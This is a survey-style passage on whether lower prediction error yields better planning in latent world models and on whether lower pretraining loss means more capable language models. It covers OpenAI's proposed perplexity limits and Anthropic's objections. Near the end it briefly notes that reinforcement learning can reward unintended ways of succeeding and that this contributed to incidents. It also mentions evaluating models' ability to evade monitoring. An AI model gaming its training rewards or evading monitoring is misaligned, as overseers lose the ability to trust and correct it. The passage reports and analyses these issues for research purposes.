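| Extra epochs | One-step error (× 1,000) | Success, all tasks | Success, rare starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
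| 4 | 2.03 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. After that, error kept falling in all three runs, but success stayed level. Across the fifteen checkpoints saved at the end of epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the starting model changes it to −0.88, but only because of the changes during the first epoch.

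Success was already near 100%, so Cheung and He added the last column to test whether it had stopped rising only because it had little room left. Success on rare starts began at 80%, rose in the first epoch and then stopped rising too, although it could still have improved.

The plateau in success is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the error changed so little. It fell by 0.00107 in the first epoch and by 0.00026 over the next four. If success had kept rising at the same rate per unit of error, it would have gained about one more percentage point. It gained 0.2 points on average, with changes of +2.0, 0 and −1.3 in the three runs. Near 94% success, detecting a one-point gain reliably would take roughly 8,000 independent tasks per model. Cheung and He had 50 tasks, each repeated with three planning seeds per training run.

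They measured this noise by testing the untouched model with different random seeds for the planner. Its success rate ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT, from 82% to 88% on a navigation task called TwoRoom, and from 58% to 84% on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. A comparison based on one run per model could therefore show a difference of ten points or more even if the models were identical.

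TwoRoom gives much stronger evidence than Cube. Further training cut prediction error on TwoRoom by 93%, and planning success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The starting model failed on about 15% of the tasks, so there was room to improve. On Cube, nearly all of the measured error came from the decoder, so further training could hardly change it.

Training for longer can also make planning worse. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), a model with three times as much training chose better plans than an ordinary checkpoint in only 6 of 18 set-ups. Combining the costs from three ordinary checkpoints led to better choices in 12. This is consistent with each checkpoint making some errors of its own, which averaging partly cancels.

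### Short and long distances

The relationship between prediction error and planning performance can reverse with the distance to the goal. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and tested it on TwoRoom, where an agent has to move between two rooms joined by a door. The table compares the released model with two that Singh trained, one before and one after correcting mistakes in how the training data was fed to the model. An error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves.

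| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed | Images the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 1 |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 3 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 3 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | – |

Success rises with accuracy for goals 25 steps away, but for goals 100 steps away the least accurate model is by far the best. With 50 steps allowed, the planner ended an average of 41 units from the goal using the least accurate model, and 117 and 123 units away using the other two. An agent moving at random ended 111 units away. Tripling the number of steps helped the planner a lot with the least accurate model but very little with the other two, so with those two it was mostly going the wrong way rather than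 running out of time.

Singh points out that these models differ in more than accuracy. The least accurate one predicts from a single image and the others from three, and with only three models, the effect of accuracy can't be separated from the effect of the number of images. Each model also comes from a single training run, and each figure in the table from 50 tasks. The differences at short distances could be due to chance, but the least accurate model's advantage at long distances is too large for that. For example, it solved 23 long-distance tasks that the released model failed, and failed only 2 that the released model solved.

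The long-distance tasks are unusual as well. Recordings in the dataset last at most 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead can come only from recordings that ran to the limit. In nearly all of those, the policy that collected the data had failed to reach its target.

Singh gives another reason to be cautious about results from single models. In a pre-registered experiment, one model reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). The corrected model reached same-room goals 6 points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant.

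Even measuring the prediction error was difficult. A layer that rescales the embeddings inflated Singh's validation loss up to 300-fold. For three training runs, this hid a steady or falling training loss.

### A planner with the wrong objective

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, later traced the long-distance failures to the planner's cost function, which works only if places that are farther apart also have embeddings that are farther apart. Singh measured both distances in the corrected model for 7,140 pairs of positions.

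| True distance | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, the cost is almost flat, so the planner cannot use it to detect progress toward the goal. Beyond about 120 units, the cost falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can count as progress. The released model has the same problem.

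Singh then kept the corrected model and changed only the cost. One new cost used a linear formula to estimate the agent's position from the embedding, then measured the distance in the room from that position to the goal. This raised success on goals 100 steps away from 26% to 88%. The other, a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two images were, raised success to 98%.

The second cost was worse at estimating straight-line distance, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.99 for the first, but it led to better plans because it reflected the wall. For the same straight-line distance, the second cost was 24% higher when the two positions were in different rooms, while the first was 4% lower.

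This is strong evidence, because the predictor was the same before and after the change. Ranking four models by their success at long distances also gave the same order as ranking them by how well their embedding distance tracked the order of true distances. With only four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

Singh goes further and says that the more accurate a model's predictions were, the less often it succeeded. The published numbers do not support this. Only three of the four models have a reported error, and the most accurate of those (0.116) succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 14% for the second most accurate (0.410).

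Accuracy mattered more once the cost was informative. Measuring distance by position raised the released model's success from 14% to 70%, still below the more accurate model's 88%. The learned cost raised it only to 34%, in a version that Singh had also trained on predicted embeddings. The released model's predicted embeddings drifted away from those of real images, and a network trained on real images was 74% less accurate on the predicted embeddings. For the corrected model, the drop was 3%.

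### Errors that do not reach the decision

Another explanation is that most of the error is in details the planner never uses. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid world where they controlled the errors. An agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter for the task, including the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The other six describe colours and moving distractors.

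They began with a perfect model and added random noise to its predictions, either in the six numbers that matter or in the six that do not. They then calculated two averages over ten predicted steps. Total error counts all twelve numbers equally. Decision-relevant error is

average of Σ w_j × (predicted value of number j − true value)²

where the weight w_j is the amount by which changing that number alters the value of the best policy. The weight is zero for the six irrelevant numbers.

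Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. In one, the noise was in numbers irrelevant to the decision, and the planner succeeded 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. In the other, nearly all the noise was in the relevant numbers, and the planner succeeded 37% of the time. Across 48 such models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with decision-relevant error. Adding seven models trained in the ordinary way changed these correlations to −0.25 and −0.84.

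The design guarantees part of this result, because the planner reads only the six relevant numbers, but the experiment still shows how weak a guide total error can be. It also shows that an error has no effect until it crosses a boundary, as with the cones of costs in routing. The planner rounds positions to whole squares, so noise of a tenth of a square did no harm, while noise of a quarter of a square lowered success to 69%.

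Which errors matter also depends on the task. Noise in one colour did no harm until the researchers changed the task so that this colour marked which of two goals was safe. Success then fell from 97% to 82%. Value equivalence has the same problem with new goals.

Decision-relevant error was much less useful for predicting success among the seven trained models. Both kinds of error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, meaning that models with higher error tended to succeed more often. The model with the lowest error on both measures had learned only the six relevant numbers, and its planner succeeded 4% of the time. Its predictions had drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

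Another model was trained on random actions, which rarely pick up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key means carrying it, so the planner treated the goal as unreachable and never succeeded. The best of the seven models, with 79% success, was trained with more weight on key pickups and door openings.

Outside a small grid world, researchers also have to work out which details matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from data, but their estimates put about 40% of the total weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Treating one irrelevant colour as relevant weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45.

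### Plans that exploit the model's errors

Searching for the plan with the best predicted outcome can also favour plans that the model gets wrong. Suppose an object moves by exactly a when the agent takes action a, but the model predicts 0.9a. In the training data, action 1 moved the object to position 1, and position 1 is now the goal. The model predicts that action 1 will reach only 0.9 and that action 1.11 will reach almost exactly 1, so the planner chooses 1.11 and the object overshoots.

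In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in two trained JEPA models on four tasks. For each recorded action, they searched for a nearby action whose predicted result was closer to the recorded outcome. They then ran these alternatives in the simulator from the same starting state. The alternatives had lower predicted errors, but on average they ended away from the recorded outcome, and farther away when they differed more from the recorded action.

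Some of this is inevitable. Repeating the recorded action in a deterministic simulator reproduces the recorded outcome, so no other action can end closer to it. In almost any imperfect model, some nearby action will have a slightly lower error than the recorded one. But in the experiment, the pattern persisted for larger changes to the action, where it is more likely to mislead a planner.

The group also trained models with a penalty whenever the alternatives had a lower average error than the recorded actions. The success rate rose in all twelve comparisons in their main test, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. They evaluated one trained model in each case and chose the penalty's settings separately for each task. Given the noise that Cheung and He measured, the smaller gains could be due to chance, although chance is less likely to explain gains in all twelve comparisons.

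In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) kept the model fixed to isolate the effect of the search. They stopped the planner after every round and ran its current plan in the simulator. On the Wall task with the DINO-WM model, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Because the model was fixed, its prediction error on any fixed test set could not have changed. The longer search had found more plans that looked better than they were, as we would expect from the optimiser's curse.

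This did not happen in all thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The remedy is to train a small network to infer the agent's actions from the predicted states, then penalise plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. On Wall, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without retraining the model. The model's errors on Wall came partly from position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Correcting the labels and training the model further gave 82%.

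*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains why average error can miss this. It proves that the planner's shortfall depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans it considers. Call that gap ε. Then

true cost of the chosen plan ≤ its predicted cost + ε

≤ predicted cost of the best plan + ε

≤ true cost of the best plan + 2ε

The middle step holds because the planner chose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. A longer search considers more plans, so it can raise ε but cannot lower it, even though the model stays the same.

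Low prediction error does give a guarantee if it holds for every action. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves that, for a plan of T steps,

regret ≤ constant × T × √(largest expected prediction error for any action)

An ordinary test set covers only the actions that somebody took, so it does not measure the quantity on the right. The bound also grows with T because errors can build up when a model predicts from its own predictions.

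### Separating the explanations

Singh's results do not fit well with compounding error of this kind as the explanation for failures at long distances. When the corrected model predicted 75 steps ahead along recorded trajectories, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. At 25 steps, which was as far ahead as the planner looked, it was 9%. The planner does not choose recorded actions, though, so the errors in its own plans may have been larger. In the grid world, compounding clearly mattered, because noise in the relevant numbers did more harm when the planner searched more steps ahead.

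Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | Correct only the parts of the prediction that the planner's cost ignores | Error falls, but success does not change |
| Compounding error | Reset the model to the true state after each predicted step | Success rises, especially for long plans |
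| Exploited errors | Search for longer with the same model | Predicted cost falls, and so does success |
| Poor planning objective | Apply the same cost to each plan's real outcome instead of its predicted one | The choice of plan hardly improves |

Min and colleagues ran the last of these tests. From each starting state, they ran 300 candidate plans in a simulator and scored each plan twice with the usual embedding cost, once using the predicted outcome and once using the real one. They then checked how closely each score's ranking of the plans matched a ranking by physical distance from the goal.

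With LeWorldModel, whether lower prediction error would improve planning depended on the task. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm task, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 with predicted outcomes to 0.98 with real ones, so the cost function was sound and the problem was the predictions. On PushT it rose from 0.19 to 0.63, which suggests that both the predictions and the cost function were flawed. On Cube it was close to zero either way, so even a perfect predictor would not have helped the planner choose. Four other kinds of model gave the same result on Cube.

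The candidate plans came from the last round of a search that selects plans for low predicted cost. The poor rankings on Reacher and PushT may therefore reflect both ordinary prediction errors and errors that the search exploited. Repeating the test with first-round plans, which are nearly random, would separate the two.

Min and colleagues also divided the prediction error into a part shared by all the plans from a given starting state and a part that differs between plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs still improved the ranking and the quality of the top plans more than correcting only the shared part. But in a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks. Training models to predict the differences between plans accurately produced no confirmed gain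 in planning over ordinary training.

To find out when one-step error matters, researchers would need to run all four tests on models with a range of errors, with several training runs for each and far more than 50 tasks. A much smaller experiment on TwoRoom would answer part of the question. Singh reports results with the new cost functions for the corrected model and the released one, but not for the least accurate model, which had reached 80% with the old cost function. If that model also reached about 98% with the learned cost function, a sevenfold difference in prediction error would have made almost no difference to planning there. If it stayed near 80%, accuracy would probably matter once the planner has a sound objective, although researchers would still have to rule out the number of images each model sees as the explanation.

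## Does lower prediction loss mean a more capable language model?

Language models allow a more direct test of prediction error than world models do, because developers train nearly all of them on the same kind of prediction. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further and use it for other tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or proving theorems. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how much people can infer about the finished system from the model's score on next-token prediction.

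### Next-token loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. Doing this for every token and averaging gives the log loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

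With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave 1% has a loss of 4.61. The pretraining loss is the average of these token losses on held-out text, measured before any later training. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A pretraining loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

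The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Minimising next-token loss is therefore maximum likelihood for whole texts, and it has the same weakness as other uses of maximum likelihood when the model class is too small.

### Why errors can grow with length

A model that writes a long answer reads its own output as it goes, so a small error near the start could lead to larger ones later. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that whether this happens depends on whether the model class contains the true distribution of texts.

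They measure how far a model is from the truth by the squared Hellinger distance. If p is the true probability of a text and q the model's, then

squared distance = sum over all texts of (√p − √q)²

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no text in common. The unsquared distance limits how bad the model's output can be. On any quality measure from 0 to 1, the model's texts score, on average, at most that distance below texts from the true distribution.

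Suppose first that the class contains the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues quote a theorem by Foster and co-authors, which covers a class of M models and n training texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model satisfies

squared distance ≤ 2 × log(M/δ) / n

This formula does not depend on H, the length of the texts in tokens. With a million models, 100,000 texts and δ = 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.00037, so average quality falls by at most 0.019, whether the texts are 10 tokens long or 10,000.

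The guarantee fails if the class does not contain the truth. Let ε² be the squared distance of the best model in the class. In some cases, the trained model's squared distance is then at least of the order of

ε² × H, up to a limit of about 1

Suppose ε² = 0.0025 and H = 400. The best model's distance is √0.0025 = 0.05, so its texts score at most 5 percentage points below the true ones. For the trained model, the formula gives a squared distance of ε²H = 1, and a distance of 1 guarantees nothing about a score that runs from 0 to 1. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the actual squared distance could be a fraction of 1 or somewhat more.

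A small example with the same numbers shows how this can happen. One training text in 400 is a corrupted file whose 400 tokens are all garbled, and every other text is clean. For simplicity, the example treats all clean tokens as one symbol and all garbled tokens as another. The model has one parameter, the probability that a token is garbled, which it applies to every token regardless of context. Maximum likelihood sets this parameter to 1/400, the overall share of garbled tokens. The table compares that model with one whose parameter is one in a million.

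| | Parameter 1/400 (trained) | Parameter 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 0.0175 | 0.0345 |
| Generated texts that are entirely clean | 37% | 99.96% |
| Squared distance from the truth | 0.79 | 0.0029 |

The trained model has half the loss of the other model, but it puts at least one garbled token into 63% of the texts it writes, while only 0.25% of real texts contain any. Under the other model, each garbled token adds 13.8 to the loss, so the corrupted file adds more than 5,500. The log loss counts each of the file's 400 tokens separately, while the squared distance counts the file once, however long it is. Training therefore gives garbled tokens some probability in every text to reduce the loss on one text in 400.

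The damage grows with text length. With 40 tokens per text instead of 400, the trained model's squared distance would be 0.10, about 40 times the lowest in the class rather than about 315 times. A model that could use the previous token would avoid the problem, because it could learn that garbled tokens always come together.

Switching to another token-by-token loss does not prevent this growth in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any training loss that sums a penalty over tokens, there are cases in which the squared distance is at least proportional to H times the best available. The ordinary log loss can do even worse if the class includes models that give almost no probability to texts that occur. Smoothing the loss keeps the factor close to H, but it requires the true probability of each token, which a learner would have when imitating another model.

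The training texts contain enough information to avoid this growth. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant whatever the length H, but it requires solving an optimisation problem that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm for a simplified class of language models with fixed features can keep the factor constant, or even let it grow only very slowly with H. If the vocabulary has two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number K, for example reducing it from 400 to 40 when K = 10, but larger values of K need more computation.

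The factor of H is therefore unavoidable for losses that add up token by token. For other methods, the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data. These are all worst-case results, so they do not show how large the error is in today's language models, whose classes are far richer than the one in the example.

### The coverage principle

The quality of a single text matters most when people use whatever the model writes first. If a program can check the answers, as tests can for software, the system can generate several answers and keep one that passes. The trained model in the corrupted-file example writes a clean text 37% of the time, but ten attempts include at least one clean text 99% of the time.

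Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a model needs for this procedure, best-of-N sampling, to succeed. Their answer is coverage, meaning that the model gives enough probability to good answers. Let π be a reference distribution of answers that does well on the task, and π̂ the model's distribution. For an answer y drawn from π, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that π(y) / π̂(y) is at least N

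Cov_N is the share of good answers that the model produces at least N times less often than the reference does, so a lower number means better coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that with about N attempts, the model's success rate falls short of the reference's by roughly Cov_N, up to constant factors. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well.

Average loss can be a poor measure of a language model's capability. For example, suppose two models answer the same questions, each with one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine-tenths of the questions and one in a million on the rest. Model B gives it 20% on every question.

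| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss on the right answer | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Success with one attempt | 81% | 20% |
| Success with 100 attempts | 90% | almost 100% |
| Cov_N for N = 100 | 10% | 0% |

Model A has the lower loss and does much better with one attempt, but model B does better with 100. On a tenth of the questions, model A would need about a million attempts to produce one right answer. Cross-entropy averages the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so high probabilities on many questions can offset a near-zero probability on a few. The coverage profile counts those few questions separately.

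The same distinction matters for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for right answers. The model has to produce a right answer before training can reward it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which success at best-of-N sampling strongly indicated success after reinforcement learning, though they add that the theory is less developed for reinforcement learning than for repeated sampling.

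Low cross-entropy does limit how bad coverage can be. The KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy of whole answers minus the lowest value any model could reach, gives the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL divergence / log(N/e), for N of at least e (about 2.72)

Suppose the model's excess loss is 0.01 per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, the divergence is 2, and with N = 1,000 the bound is 34%. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, the divergence is 20 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 10% would take e^201 attempts.

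Actual coverage can be far better than that. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and varied the length of the answers. At the end of training, KL divergence increased in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not depend on length. During training, KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the models had few attempts. With many attempts, coverage was the better predictor, and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence led to worse results than using a tournament designed to find a checkpoint with good coverage.

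A model can have terrible cross-entropy but good coverage when its training data omit a rare event. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and the training data contain 500 cases. There is a 61% chance that the data include no example of it, in which case maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the event does sometimes happen, but the model still covers 99.9% of cases. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage generally improves faster with more data than cross-entropy does, and faster still for larger N. Their coverage principle is that next-token training produces good coverage although coverage is not its objective.

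Their main theorems assume that the model class contains the true distribution, and errors grow with length when it doesn't. An extension shows that maximum likelihood can still find a model with good coverage when every model in the class has high cross-entropy. Good coverage of the training text helps only if that text contains good answers to the task. Developers cannot measure coverage directly, because the formula includes the true probability of each answer. Computing cross-entropy requires only the model's own probabilities, which is one reason developers report it.

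### A shared limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large collection of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a system that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. A token that the system gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token given one eighth takes three. On this view, new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression.

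OpenAI had tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The test text for every model since GPT-3.5 has been OpenAI's own code, which it keeps out of training. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the researchers who built that model, OpenAI uses this code because it is not public, so a model can't score well by memorising it. One of the researchers summed up the view behind the test as "Lower test loss means greater intelligence".

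Pachocki published these figures:

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where further transformative abilities are expected | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

The differences look small because the loss is measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged per token. If two models split text into the same tokens, a drop of 0.15, from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, makes a typical 100-token passage e^15, or more than three million, times as probable.

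The essay proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limits would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Pachocki expects today's methods of auditing models to become less reliable as the loss falls.

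METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the data for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

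Two lines fitted to 13 points can be interpreted in other ways. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the break probably reflects OpenAI's own history. In this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and extending it into the future would be a mistake. gw considers this the leading explanation, but not a certain one.

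Anthropic's loss curve gives this some support. In METR's comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

### Equal losses, unequal systems

In this dispute, it is easy to confuse the claim that loss forecasts how strong a base model (the model after pretraining) will be with the claim that loss measures what the finished system can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts the first claim and rejects the second in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems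 and write code, among other things.

The evidence comes from OpenAI's published losses and the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

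The table also supports the first claim. Of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher, and neither had the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. This is only one comparison, but larger studies agree. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had reached the same pretraining loss with different numbers of parameters and amounts of data. Models that shared a corpus, tokenizer and architecture performed about equally well on later tasks. So if two models are otherwise similar, their losses are a good guide to which is the stronger base model.

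Even for base models, loss may not be the best tool for forecasting accuracy on standard tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several tests. It extrapolated better than the usual method, which forecasts the loss, then converts it into accuracy, and can introduce errors at each step.

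A forecast of a model's general strength does not specify which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A stronger base model also does not guarantee a stronger finished system. Chen and colleagues list five studies in which starting later training from a better next-token predictor did not reliably improve results.

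Trends over time show the difference between prediction loss and capability more clearly than comparing any two models does. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Yet capabilities improved faster during those years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

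The mismatch then reversed in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss started to fall steeply, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break. In an unfinished note, three METR researchers offer the hypothesis that models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how much it gains from writing more tokens before it answers. The capability indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score well through either ability. If the hypothesis is right, pretraining loss tracks only the first of the two abilities that a finished system combines.

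Coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts is right, suggests how pretraining and reinforcement learning combine. A base model that gives the right answer a probability of 5% will usually fail on the first attempt, but 100 attempts will include a right answer more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise the chance of succeeding on the first attempt without changing the base model or its loss. Two systems built on equally good predictors can therefore perform very differently, as GPT-4o and o1 do. On this account, pretraining still matters because it determines which right answers later training can realistically find.

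Pachocki's best evidence for the broader claim is that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. But a base model only continues text, so those results presumably also depended on later training and on how long the system could work on each problem. The results are consistent with a low loss being necessary, but they can't show that it was sufficient.

### How developers could game a limit

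A research team that uses loss to choose between its own models has no reason to inflate it, but a developer facing a capability limit based on loss would, because a model with a higher loss would count as less capable. This is a form of Goodhart's law. Kaplan warns that changes to the training set-up or test format could easily raise the measured loss without making the model weaker.

Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler way to raise a model's loss without changing its answers would be to reserve 7% of every prediction for a meaningless token and delete that token from everything the model writes. The probability of every real token would fall by 7%, so the loss would rise by −log(0.93), or about 0.07, enough to move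 a model from 0.69 to 0.76. The model's relative preferences among real tokens would stay the same, and so would its answers. An inspector with access to the model could detect this trick, but only if they thought to look for it.

Even if developers reported their losses honestly, the numbers would be hard to compare because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. If the word is one token, its loss is 2.08. If it is two tokens, the total is still 2.08 but the average per token is 1.04, even though the prediction is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its published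 curve may not correct for the change.

The measured loss also depends on the test text. Each company uses its own private code, so nobody outside can repeat the measurement, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI names no outside verifier in its essays on limits. A common public test would let people compare models, but developers could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. An independent body could keep a test secret and run it on every model. That would allow comparison, but developers could still build models to score badly.

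Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Training that rewards success can also reward unintended ways of achieving it, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that developers could use the time at the limit to find better ways of training models.

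Kaplan would also track the finished system's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they have weaknesses too, since a capability score depends on which tasks the index includes and how hard the evaluators try to get the best performance out of the model. OpenAI's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so the two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give pretraining loss.

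### Progress at a fixed loss

If developers obeyed a limit on loss and did not game it, later training would still improve their systems. Ivanov estimated by how much, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

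capability = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

Capability here is the finished model's score on Epoch's index. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. About half of that progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued with no improvement in the base model's loss.

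The formula explains 90% of the variation in capability. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's curve shows only that recent models train on more code. Restricting the sample to one company's models changed the estimate more, but its margin of error still included 52%.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but stresses that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. The sample includes only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came with the first of them. The estimate also comes from years when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. Under a limit, they would put more money and talent into later training, so progress might slow by less than half. But if the base model stopped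 improving, later training could run out of right answers to reinforce, and progress would slow by more than half. Researchers could test this by giving the same base model several generations of later training and recording when the gains start to shrink.
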